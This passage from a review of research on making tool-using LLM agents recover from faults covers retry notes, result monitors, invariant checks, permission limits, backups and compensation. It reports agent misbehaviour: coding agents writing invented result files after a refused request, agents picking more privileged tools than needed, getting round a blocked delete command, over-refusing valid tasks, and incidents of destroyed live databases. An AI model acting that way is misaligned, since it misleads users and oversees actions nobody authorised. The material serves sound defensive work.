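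The note had a serious side effect in Llama models. When Woo and colleagues removed the failed call from the history, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after being denied access. It stopped in none of 60 cases, even with the added instruction "Do not call any tool again". It stopped in 59 of 60 when the failed call stayed and the note followed in a new user message. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary format, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the failed call kept and the note placed after it.

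Woo and colleagues therefore kept the failed call and added the note as a new message. They built this method into an inference engine, the software that runs a model, and tested it on part of ToolMaze. The success rate on loud faults rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3-8B improved most clearly, from 3% to 43% on transient faults. In these runs, a model passed after a permanent fault by stopping, not by completing the task.

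The gains came from a fairly crude detector that inferred the kind of error from the message's wording. It gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's loud faults, wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. When the harness was given the exact kind of fault, success was another 17 to 19 points higher. Tool developers could supply much of this information by stating in each error message whether retrying can succeed.

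On Kraishan's 24 tasks, the notes made no measurable difference (−1.1 and +0.5 points). The notes could do little because only the missing tool had clearly affected the outcome of those tasks, and the detector classed that error as ambiguous and gave no guidance.

Woo and colleagues also ran a small test with a coding agent, Qwen Code, on six tasks with each of two models. The agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it with tests. When the service refused access, the right response was to report the refusal. Without the note, Qwen3-8B wrote a result file in two of its six runs and Qwen3-32B in three. The service had supplied no data, so the agent must have invented the contents. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs, made one request each time and never wrote a file.

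Twelve runs are too few to show how often agents do this, but they show how an obvious failure can become hard to notice. The agent received a clear refusal, but the next program or person would have found an ordinary file in the expected place.

The notes didn't always help. When the service failed only temporarily, Qwen3-32B passed the tests in every run with the note and in half the runs without it, but Qwen3-8B passed in 33% of runs with the note and 50% without it. Telling a model to retry also risks duplicate payments.

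### Can developers teach recovery?

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of tool failure, whereas most training examples for tool use show tools that work. They inserted tool errors into existing trajectories and had GPT-5 write the steps to repair each one, producing more than 50,000 examples. When a tool failed during a task, their system also looked up the most similar of about 55 stored errors and carried out the recovery action listed for it.

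Gemma-3-12B recovered from 23.8% of failures before training and from 89.7% with both training and lookup of stored cases. Without the stored cases, the trained model recovered from 61.4%, so training and lookup each contributed a large share of the improvement. The extra attempts raised the average length of a task from about two steps to about three.

The gains would probably be smaller elsewhere. GPT-5 wrote the repairs, simulated the tools and graded the results against a list of expected recovery strategies, which gave an advantage to a model trained to imitate its repairs. Vuddanti and colleagues also report strong results on errors the models had never seen, but those recovery rates match the main results after rounding, so they add little independent evidence. The paper calls its gains of 57% and 66% relative, but they are differences in percentage points.

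Chen and colleagues tested training more carefully by controlling what each task required. In some tasks the original tool worked after a retry, in some the agent had to switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest neither option worked. They trained small Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. They also wrote recovery notes for the prompt. These listed equivalent tools, rules for retrying, checking and handing over to a person, and estimates of how often past runs had recovered from each error.

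The table shows the share of 402 new retail tasks that each version completed despite faults, using only the benchmark's original tools.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| With recovery notes | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| With training | 26.4% | 37.4% |
| With both | 40.8% | 41.4% |

The notes helped more than the training, and they need no change to the model. The best version still completed far fewer tasks than the original 4B model did without faults (64.3%). The fault rate was deliberately high, however. When only 5% of calls could fail, the combination raised the 4B model's success rate from 53.2% to 62.2%.

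Part of the notes' benefit depended on feedback that many real systems lack. Chen and colleagues updated the estimates after every task, using the benchmark's check of whether the agent had succeeded. In a separate comparison on all 1,339 retail tasks, the notes raised the success rate from 23.2% to 41.6% with these updates and to 37.8% without them, so most of the gain came from information the developers had prepared in advance.

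The notes worked best when the agent could see an error, because a list of substitutes is of little use if the agent doesn't know which result to distrust. When tools timed out, the notes raised the success rate from 12.4% to 32.5%. When a tool returned a false fact, the success rate fell from 33.8% to 29.2% with the notes alone and rose to 39.8% with the notes and training.

Training gave the agent no credit for stopping at the right moment, because the benchmark never counted a task without a working route as a success. Chen and colleagues say they haven't shown that the model learned to stop. The prompt included instructions on when to hand over to a person, and training could only discourage the model from giving up on tasks it might still complete.

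The simulation also made retries safer than they often are. Whenever a tool returned an error, the simulator had not carried out the call, so a retry could never repeat a completed change. An agent trained this way could learn to assume that a timeout means nothing happened, and so retry `issue_refund` when the first refund had already gone through.

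## How can a wrong result be caught before the agent acts on it?

Training and prompts help agents recover mostly from faults they can see. To catch silent faults, the harness can test a result with ordinary code or another model before the agent uses it. The faults a test can catch depend on what it can compare the result with.

### Format, range, agreement and state

A *format check* needs only the tool's schema. It rejects a reply whose total is missing or is a word instead of a number. A *range check* also needs facts about the possible values, for example that every order total is above zero and that this shop has never sold more than $500 of goods in one order. An *agreement check* compares the result with the request, an earlier result or a second source. A *state check* reads the shop's records after an action to see what changed.

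The table applies these checks to the refund for one of the three mugs in order A-1047, for which the customer paid $48.60.

| Fault | Checks that pass it | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The reply has no total | None | Format |
| The wrapper fills in 0.00 for a missing total | Format | Range |
| The total arrives in cents, as 4860 | Format | Range, if the shop has set an upper limit |
| The service returns the record for order A-1074 | Format, range | Agreement between the order numbers in the call and the reply |
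| The total is from before the discount, 54.00 | Format, range, agreement with list prices | Agreement with the payment record |
| The payment service pays $16.20 twice | Format, range, agreement | State |

An agreement check can accept a wrong total and reject the correct one. Suppose the check multiplies quantity by list price. Three mugs at $18.00 come to $54.00, so the stale total passes, while the correct total of $48.60 fails because it includes the discount. Checking that the refund is a third of the total also misses the error, since $18.00 is a third of $54.00. Only the payment record reveals the error, because it doesn't depend on the order service's cache.

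A state check would also pass the $18.00 refund, because it would find one refund of the amount the agent requested and couldn't show that the request was wrong. The check also runs after the money has left, although it can still keep the agent from paying again.

The harness can check the agent's request as well. If the agent swaps two digits and looks up A-1074, the reply will match the call, so the harness has to compare the call with the customer's message. Gurram recommends this comparison for catching wrong arguments that fit the schema. The comparison separated altered runs from normal ones in a replay of recorded runs, but Gurram gives this result little weight because the test design partly guaranteed it.

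### Notes on suspicious results

Writing such rules by hand for hundreds of tools would take a long time. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, used a program to derive them from runs in which every tool worked. The program looks for patterns in each tool's results, such as a field that is always positive, repeats an argument of the call or takes only a few values. It also looks for fixed arithmetic relations between two fields. A rule must hold in every example, and each kind of rule requires a minimum number of examples. From 400 fault-free runs of ToolMaze tasks, the program derived 15,041 rules in under two seconds, without calling a model.

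When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves it in place and attaches a note. In one case, a weather tool that had always returned the temperature as a whole number returned text instead. The note named the field, the expected type and the type received. It also listed the original tool and a substitute as possible sources for the temperature. The agent was free to ignore the note.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on 80 tasks from ToolMaze's two hardest levels, each with a quiet fault. Every model attempted each task once with the monitor and once without, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain the gain. The rules for each task came only from other tasks.

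| Model | Completed without the monitor | Completed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 of 80 | 27 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 of 80 | 25 of 80 |
| All four | 35 of 320 (10.9%) | 90 of 320 (28.1%) |

In 62 pairs, the model succeeded only with the monitor, and in 7 only without it. Without the monitor, the two DeepSeek models completed 27 of 160 tasks, and letting them reason at length did not change that number.

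The remaining 72% of runs failed even with the monitor. Some of the tasks were hard even without faults. On a separate set of fault-free ToolMaze tasks, the DeepSeek models completed only 65%. The monitor also missed some faults, but that explains only part of the failures. In a repeat of the test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 67 of the 80 runs contained at least one note, yet the model completed only 25 tasks. A shop therefore can't rely on a note alone to protect a payment. Some of the failed runs may not have ended in a wrong action, however, because a task that the agent abandoned also counts as a failure.

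The list of tools seems to be the useful part of the note. In another experiment, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general warning to every result. The models completed 29 of 114 tasks with no warning, 30 with a warning that didn't list usable tools, and 43 with one that did. Naming the violated property made no measurable difference, though the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points.

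The monitor was less useful when agents could finish the task despite the fault. On τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted 50 retail tasks with two different faults. When an order had an impossible status, the monitor raised the number of completed tasks from 6 to 20. When the payment no longer matched the total for the items, a fault that resembles the stale total, the number stayed at 35. With the monitor, the agent completed nine tasks it had failed without it, but failed nine it had previously completed.

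False alarms can also do harm. In 114 fault-free ToolMaze runs, the monitor attached a mistaken note in 14. The models completed 74 tasks with or without the monitor, with five tasks succeeding only with it and five only without it. If the true effects were at the unfavourable ends of the measured intervals, the monitor would do more good than harm only if at least 32% of tasks contained a fault.

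The monitor can catch only the kinds of error its rules can express. For a further test, someone who had not seen the rules designed eight faults based on the production incidents that Wu collected, and the monitor flagged about 46% of them. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it caught 25 of 30 faults that changed a structured value, but only 6 of 27 faults inside plausible text. The monitor did not change how many tasks the models completed. But without it, a wrong value reached a later tool call or the final answer in 27 of the 122 cases where this could be traced, and 17 of those runs still counted as successes.

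### Withholding the result

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, built a harness called SilentGuard that can withhold a suspicious result. It tests *invariants*, properties that every correct result must have. For a count with two conditions A and B, the invariant is:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the shop had 500 orders in March and the agent requests the number that arrived damaged from the order service. If the service ignores the damage filter, it returns 500. The harness then requests the number of undamaged March orders and again gets 500. The two counts add up to 1,000 when they should add up to 500, so the service can't have applied the filter correctly.

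Other exact rules come from the service's documentation or from the request. The harness rejects calls with undocumented parameters and checks that every record in a list matches the filter. SilentGuard also uses rules derived with Panthi and Abdelfattah's method. Those rules can be wrong because they reflect only past examples.

When a result breaks a rule, SilentGuard repeats the call once. If the new result also breaks an exact rule, the harness removes the value and tells the agent to query differently or say that it can't determine the answer. If the agent reports an unverified count anyway, the harness rejects it twice and then gives "cannot be determined" as the answer. For a derived rule, the harness only warns. It would withhold a value only if the rule had at least 98 clean examples, and no derived rule in the tests had more than 52.

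Dip and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 36 counting tasks with six kinds of fault that recurred on every call. The table gives the average results.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers, with faults | Correct answers, with faults | Correct answers, no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning that names tools for recovery | 37.2% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
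| Warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

The plain warning did little here because agents tended to report a number even when they had identified it as suspect. The notes in ToolMaze could point to another tool with the right data, but here the same fault recurred on every call, so the agent usually had to decline to answer. SilentGuard mostly changed wrong answers to "cannot be determined" and seldom recovered the correct count.

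SilentGuard had a similar effect on three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, reducing their rate of wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. When Dip and colleagues told these models to run the check themselves, the models gave wrong answers only 4.5% of the time. But their rate of correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused most of those tasks. With SilentGuard, they answered 98.1% of the fault-free tasks correctly.

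Of 15 public research services, 11 had the fault that SilentGuard targets, silently mishandling at least one plausible mistake in a request. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. In a test, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine services with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5% and lowered wrong ones from 89.8% to 21.3%. Its parameter check alone did as well, because it turned the silent fault into an error message that agents could use to correct the call.

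The exact count rule raised no false alarms on 49 correct answers from real services, but it can reject a correct count if the total changes between queries, if some records have no value for the condition and so belong to neither group, or if the service mishandles "not". The derived rules seem to have done more harm. On fault-free ToolMaze tasks, agents succeeded 52.5% of the time with SilentGuard and 57.1% with Outcome Monitors.

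SilentGuard also misses errors that still satisfy its equations. On six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues wrote after finishing the harness, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. Another version, designed to compute the right count itself, returned more correct answers on these faults but also marked 49 wrong counts as verified.

The main limitation for the refund is that `get_order` looks up a single record. Dip and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 13 public services and found that an exact check was possible for all 43 search and list operations but only 5 of 16 lookups by identifier. They also suggest reading a record back after writing it, but didn't test this.

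### Choosing a repair for each fault

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system that combines checking with repair. The system classifies a failure and picks a matching response within a fixed budget. For example, it retries after a timeout, corrects a malformed argument or fetches evidence again if it is outdated. A verifier then checks the outcome.

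The results for detectable faults come from 100 artificial tasks at six fault rates, including zero. The system completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for a version that only retried. It did better partly because it chose suitable repairs, since with a single recovery attempt allowed, it completed 94.0% and the retry-only version 85.3%. The overall completion rate is higher because many runs had no fault. The system completed 79.3% of runs with a timeout and 75.3% of runs with an unavailable tool. The verifier made no difference to success on detectable faults.

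The verifier mattered only for plausible wrong values, which Babu and Agrawal tested separately. Adding it cut the rate of undetected wrong outputs from 17.6% to 0%, and every task succeeded. But the verifier used the benchmark's own success criteria, which also defined which outputs were wrong. In the refund task, this would be like giving the verifier the correct amount, $16.20, in advance. The result therefore shows that the system can repair an error once a reliable check finds it, but provides little evidence about how to find one.

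These experiments simulated the model's behaviour. In a small test with a live model, the system completed 30 of 30 runs with the verifier and 29 without it.

### Fewer wrong answers from answering less

A safeguard can reduce wrong answers just by making the agent answer less often. Suppose an agent gives 40 wrong answers to 100 questions. If the harness blocks half of its answers at random, about 20 wrong ones remain, even though nothing was done to identify errors. An experiment testing whether a check detects errors therefore has to compare it with random blocking at the same rate.

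Gurram tested a simple runtime monitor that stopped a task after the second failed tool call or when the final answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor abstained on 33.5% of 600 tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random abstention at the same rate would have lowered that share to 37.1% (55.8% × 0.665), so the monitor's choice of tasks accounts for only about 4 points of the 23-point drop.

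Even that advantage disappeared when Gurram scored 475 of the tasks with the program that checks the whole run. The monitor abstained on 186 of them. Without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong, but a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of this gap reflects ordinary variation between runs, but there is no sign that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

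The rule about unsupported numbers did badly partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates. The rule about failed calls did better under the original scoring, but most of the failed calls happened because the prompt didn't show the tools' schemas. When Gurram added the schemas, the rule fired in only 2.7% of runs.

SilentGuard can also be compared with random abstention. On faulted tasks alone, it left 1.7% of tasks with a wrong answer, but it gave so few answers that abstaining at random at the same rate would have left only about 3.4%. Its advantage is clearer when most tasks have no fault, because it seldom withholds a good result. For a mixture with faults in 25% of tasks, Dip and colleagues calculated that SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and that 3.3% of its answers would be wrong. Without a guard, agents would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of their answers would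 be wrong. Randomly dropping answers until only 67% of tasks had one would not change that error rate.

How often a check should hold back an action depends on how much harm comes from blocking a correct action and from allowing a wrong one. A shop that delays a valid refund by an hour can still pay it, but it may never recover money it sent to the wrong customer. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes setting a minimum level of safety and then allowing as many correct actions as possible.

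### When does a second model help?

If an agent proposes a wrong refund in 5% of cases and a second model misses 20% of those errors, 1% of all cases still end in a wrong refund (0.05 × 0.20). This calculation only works if the 20% is the miss rate on this agent's errors. The second model might miss 20% of errors in general but miss every error caused by an outdated order total, because it reads the same outdated record. If all the wrong refunds came from outdated totals, all 5% would get through.

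Checking an agent's results with a model from another developer doesn't guarantee that the two models will make independent errors. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) recommends testing both models on the same cases and measuring how often the checker fails when the first model fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies shared information as the central difficulty, since a checker often sees only what the agent saw.

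In Dip and colleagues' experiments, a judge prevented far more wrong answers when it had separate evidence. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, checked the seven models' tool results, and the harness blocked those it rejected. Under faults, 70.8% of answers were still wrong when the judge didn't see the results of the extra count queries, compared with 6.1% when it did. When the judge had that evidence but could only advise the agent, 71.2% were wrong. Even with the evidence, the judge also flagged 13.9% of fault-free runs.

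Checking calls with a second model can also cost much more than checking them with rules. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared their monitor with a reviewer that used the same model as the agent and checked each call before it ran. On 80 further ToolMaze tasks with two DeepSeek models, agents completed 29 of 160 runs without either, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with the monitor. The cost rose from $1.85 to $11.09 with the reviewer and to $1.98 with the monitor. The reviewer was adapted from a published method, so a better-tuned version might do better.

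Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, measured a modest gain from adding safeguards to newer agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. Six models wrote records for simulated patients, and some cases included a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. Without extra safeguards, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error. Fixed rules lowered the rate to 16.7%, though the difference could be due to chance. Adding Gemma-4-31B as a checker lowered it to 13.2%, a further drop of 3.5 points (95% interval 0.7 to 6.3).

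The checker could read the same documents as the agent, including the misleading ones. Agents usually opened the misleading document, so most of these errors came from trusting it. Between 64% and 68% of the blocked actions would have caused no error. The harness returned blocked actions to the agent for revision. The share of successful tasks did not measurably fall, but every unnecessary block takes time.

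A model can sometimes usefully check its own work. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes this to the checker's narrower task and new evidence. A model has many things to attend to while producing an answer, but as a checker it can look up one doubtful claim. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten models working in a command line almost always checked their solutions. The errors they reported were usually real, but they missed many others and repaired only about half of those they found.

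*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) turns this self-check into a search for evidence against an action. Before any call that would change something, the model states what the call should achieve and lists specific ways it could be wrong. It then tests them using earlier results or new read-only calls. For the refund, it might suspect that the total predates the discount and look up the payment. If a test confirms a suspicion, the harness holds back the call and the model writes a new one.

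Oh and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, with Qwen3.5-27B in both roles. On the harder tasks, success rose from 58.4% to 84.7% with the model's reasoning mode on and from 48.0% to 81.5% with it off. A rival method that looked for evidence in favour of each action reached 69.8% at best. The method's gains were much larger here than in the radiology study, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. AppWorld's difficulty comes mainly from facts the agent hasn't looked up, which working tools can supply. The check starts only when the agent proposes a change, so it can't catch a refund the agent forgets to issue.

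## How can the damage be limited when an error gets through?

No check catches every error, so some wrong calls will run. The harm they do depends on what the agent is allowed to do and on whether anyone can reverse the change. For example, if the payment service never refunds more than the customer paid, a misread total can't cost the shop more than that amount.

### Access that fits the task

An agent can't delete a database through an account that can only read it. The shop could let its agent read orders and issue refunds, but not delete orders or change prices. A wrong tool result could still cause a wrong refund, but the agent couldn't change the price list because of it.

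The account or the service has to enforce limits on access, because a model may choose broader access than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents in eight domains on tasks that a tool with few privileges could complete. Agents commonly chose a more powerful tool anyway, and temporary tool failures made this worse. Instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection after such failures. Filters that look for dangerous commands are also easy to get around. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that an agent blocked from using `rm` can delete the same file with Python's `os.remove`.

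Short-lived permissions also limit the damage. An agent may find a token left over from another job, as the PocketOS agent did, but the token is useless if it expired when that job ended.

Keeping test and live systems separate protects against commands sent to the wrong target. The Replit and Opus 5 agents could both reach a live database from where they were working. If the test machine has no address or password for the live database, a mistaken command fails instead of destroying customer records. Giving the two databases different names isn't enough. Separation can't help when a task has to change the live system, but the agent can rehearse the change on a copy first.

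The case for narrow permissions and separate systems is based on conventional software practice and incidents like these, not on controlled tests comparing agents with broad and narrow access.

### Previews and limits on a single call

A preview, or dry run, shows what a change would do before it happens. For a price update, it might list 500 products with their old and new prices. This helps when the agent has misjudged which records a command will affect, for example by selecting every product instead of only the mugs. The harness should apply exactly the change it previewed, and refuse if the records have changed since. The preview itself must also be harmless, unlike the comparison command that emptied the Opus 5 user's database.

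Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent work normally but keeps its changes in a separate layer until the user reviews and accepts them. YoloFS also takes snapshots, so the agent can see which files a command altered and return to an earlier state. In 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other three, the change looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

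Holding back a message or a payment is harder, because the agent may need the reply. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts such actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking the whole task. In 45 workflows built to break a rule, such as by putting a secret into a team message, Cordon stopped every violation in time, while existing defences stopped 14. Undoing local changes took about 4 milliseconds. A check of this kind would still release an $18.00 refund based on a stale total, because the refund breaks no rule. An agent that needs a hotel's confirmation number also can't continue while the booking is in the outbox.

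The harness can limit how much one call changes without interpreting the task. Before a database makes a change permanent, it can report how many records the change affects. If the agent is trying to delete one duplicate order and the count is 4,000, the harness can cancel the transaction.

Limits on single calls don't stop a loop of small ones, so the shop also needs a limit on the total. Stacked retries could turn one $16.20 refund into 27 refunds. If the payment service never refunds more than the $48.60 the customer paid for the order, only three go through. The shop still loses $32.40, and the limit wouldn't block the $18.00 refund. The evidence for such limits again comes from conventional software.

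### Delayed deletion and backups

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, because the service hides the data at once but erases it later. Railway now waits 48 hours. The delay doesn't protect values that the agent overwrites unless the service also keeps old versions. Whoever can request a deletion should not be able to shorten the delay, because an agent trying to free up space could then skip it.

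Backups can restore overwritten values and deletions that nobody noticed in time, provided the agent's credentials can't change or delete the backups. If a copy is on the same volume and under the same account as the original, a single call can delete both. The shop also has to keep several generations of backups, because if 300 prices have been wrong for two months, every copy from those months contains the wrong prices. Someone should regularly restore a copy to a test machine, because a backup can fail unnoticed, as one did for 60 days in the personal assistant that Wu followed.

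Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which give some indication of how often people lack a usable copy. Among the cases with a known outcome, users recovered the data easily in 31%, recovered it with substantial effort in 29%, and permanently lost some or all of it in the remaining 40%. The 40% figure is probably too high for ordinary accidents, because people are more likely to report a permanent loss than a file they restored in a minute, and some of the cases were demonstrated attacks. Delayed deletion and separate backups, both standard in conventional software, are useful regardless of why the data disappeared.

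### Compensation: a reversal for every step

A backup of the shop's database can't bring back money that has gone to another company. For a step such as a payment, *compensation* defines in advance another step that reverses it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method for databases in 1987 under the name *saga*. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied it to language model agents.

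Suppose an agent books a trip in this order:

| Step | Action | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a seat on the flight | Cancel the reservation |
| 2 | Charge the card $900 for the whole trip | Refund $900 |
| 3 | Book the hotel | Cancel the booking |
| 4 | Email the itinerary to the customer | None |

An agent reserves a seat and charges a card, then finds that the hotel is full. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that first retries the failed step if the problem is temporary, then looks for an alternative, such as another hotel. If neither works, the software reverses the completed steps, starting with the last, so it refunds the card and then cancels the seat. In Chang and Geng's notation, where Tᵢ is a step and Cᵢ its reversal, the sequence is T₁, T₂, a failed T₃, C₂, C₁.

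The order of the steps matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the refund request has to name an active reservation, cancelling the seat first would make the refund impossible.

Recovery is easier when the hotel refuses the booking than when the request times out, because after a timeout the hotel may still have reserved the room. If it has, a harness that reverses only the steps it knows are complete will cancel the flight and leave the customer with a hotel bill. The harness should look up the hotel booking before it reverses anything.

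Reversals can fail too. If the refund times out, the harness can repeat it with the same idempotency key. If the refund keeps failing, the seat has to stay reserved in this example, and a person needs to know that the customer is still $900 short. RAC's published procedure stops at the first failed reversal and reports the error. The Atomix system (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) marks the step as unresolved and passes it to the operator. In either case, the agent must not tell the customer that it has cancelled everything.

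A successful reversal can still leave some of the damage in place. If an agent cancels a mistaken hotel booking, the hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and the refund may take days. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversals get harder when several agents change the same records, because undoing one agent's work can disrupt another's.

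### Why irreversible steps go last

The email can't be unsent, so the agent should send it only after every earlier step has succeeded. If it went out after step 2, the customer would have an itinerary for a trip that no longer exists. The plan would also be better if the agent reserved the seat and the room before charging the customer. Many card companies also allow a hold, which sets the money aside without taking it.

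Mohammadi and colleagues tested this rule with real email and web messages. Atomix runs reversible steps immediately but holds irreversible ones until the whole group of steps has succeeded. They ran 500 trials in which the task failed and the message should never have gone out:

| Method | Messages sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 of 500 |
| Restoring a saved state and retrying | 200 of 500 |
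| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix, with the message tool wrongly labelled | 300 of 500 |

All of the methods delivered the messages in another 500 trials that called for delivery. Two older techniques also made no mistakes, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much depends on a developer labelling each tool correctly. Atomix also can't protect a task with two irreversible steps if the second fails after the first has taken effect.

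### How much do reversals help agents?

Few agent systems can reverse changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with ordinary agents built on LangGraph. In SagaLLM, a language model plans the whole task in advance, including the reversals. In RAC, the agent works step by step, each call is logged, and ordinary software carries out the reversals. Developers can list pairs of actions and reversals, such as `book_flight` and `cancel_flight`, or RAC can use a model to find them. The table shows the combined results of three tasks, each run three times, in which the instructions didn't mention the failures that would occur.

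| System | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Ordinary agent with recovery instructions | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SagaLLM | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

With GPT-5.4, a few instructions in the prompt did as well as RAC. The totals are also weak evidence about reversals, because only one task required any. In that task, the agent booked flights for three people, the third booking always failed, and the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none with GPT-5.4, and the ordinary agents never did. SagaLLM's low scores may be partly due to the version tested, since its published code didn't run and Perera and colleagues had to repair it.

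On five planning tasks, RAC used 9,000 to 33,000 tokens per task, while SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000. When errors took SagaLLM outside its original plan, it often replanned the whole task. In one extra run without limits, it used 5 million tokens and made about 34,000 unnecessary reversals before abandoning the task. But on simulated telephone support, RAC used more tokens than SagaLLM (176,000 against 100,000), apparently because it completed 99% of the tasks while SagaLLM handed nearly all of them to a person.

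If RAC can't find a reversal for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is risky because it would treat sending an email the same way as a lookup.

Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 30 simulated retail tasks and gave each call a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. With most other methods, including compensation alone, the figure was 0% to 7%. Restoring a saved state and retrying reached 53%, which is not statistically different from the Atomix result, so Atomix's clearest advantage is with irreversible steps.

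Reversals work on completed steps, but a fault can leave a step half done. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) introduced the same kind of fault at different moments in four tasks, including a database change and a file upload. It tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 and counted only tasks that the agent completed when nothing failed.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Change complete, reply lost |
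|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

All the successes in the middle column came from one task, in which the check found a new server already running and the agent only had to direct traffic to it. In another task, the version control program Git couldn't continue because the interrupted command had left a lock file behind, and the recovery method had no step for removing it. Sah and colleagues didn't test compensation, but the result suggests that developers also have to define a repair for a half-finished step, or use a service that carries out each step completely or not at all.

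### Resuming after an interruption

If the agent's own machine crashes after charging the card, starting the trip booking again could charge the customer twice. Saved progress avoids this if the harness writes to its log at the right moments. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a workable order:

1. Before a tool with side effects runs, the harness writes the call to the log.
2. When the result arrives, the harness writes it to the log before showing it to anyone.
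3. After a crash, the harness reuses every saved result and doesn't run those calls again.
4. If a call has no saved result, the harness tells the model that the outcome is unknown and that it should check before repeating the call.

After a crash during step 2 of the trip, the log would contain the flight reservation and its result, but only the attempt to charge the card. The agent would keep the seat, check whether the payment went through, and then go on to the hotel.

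As in Xu's trials, you can't tell from the log alone whether the charge went through. In a similar crash test in *Nexus* (2026), the system correctly paused because of the log, but when the caller told it to retry without checking, the service made the change a second time in all six runs.

Conventional software has long resumed interrupted work by replaying it from a log, and engines such as Temporal do this for business processes. *LogAct* (2026) explains that this method suits agents poorly because the engines need a program that fixes the steps in advance, while an agent decides each step as it goes. If the harness ran the model again from the start, the model might choose a different flight, and the saved results would no longer match. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) therefore recommends saving every model output as well as every tool response.

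An agent can also use saved progress to go back on purpose. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the conversation and the working files before each decision, so a stuck agent can return to an earlier point with a note on what it tried. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both completed more this way than by carrying on, starting over or having another model review each action. The harness restores earlier results from the log, so messages sent before the return point don't go out twice. Going back doesn't recall messages sent after that point, and the agent may send them again.

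Pausing for a person's approval is also an interruption, and it can go wrong in the same way. In a live test in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), after a person approved a call and the tool ran, a second resume supplied an edited decision. The software ignored the edit and ran the tool again with the old value. If the tool had issued a refund, the customer would have received the original amount twice.

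### Which actions should a person approve?

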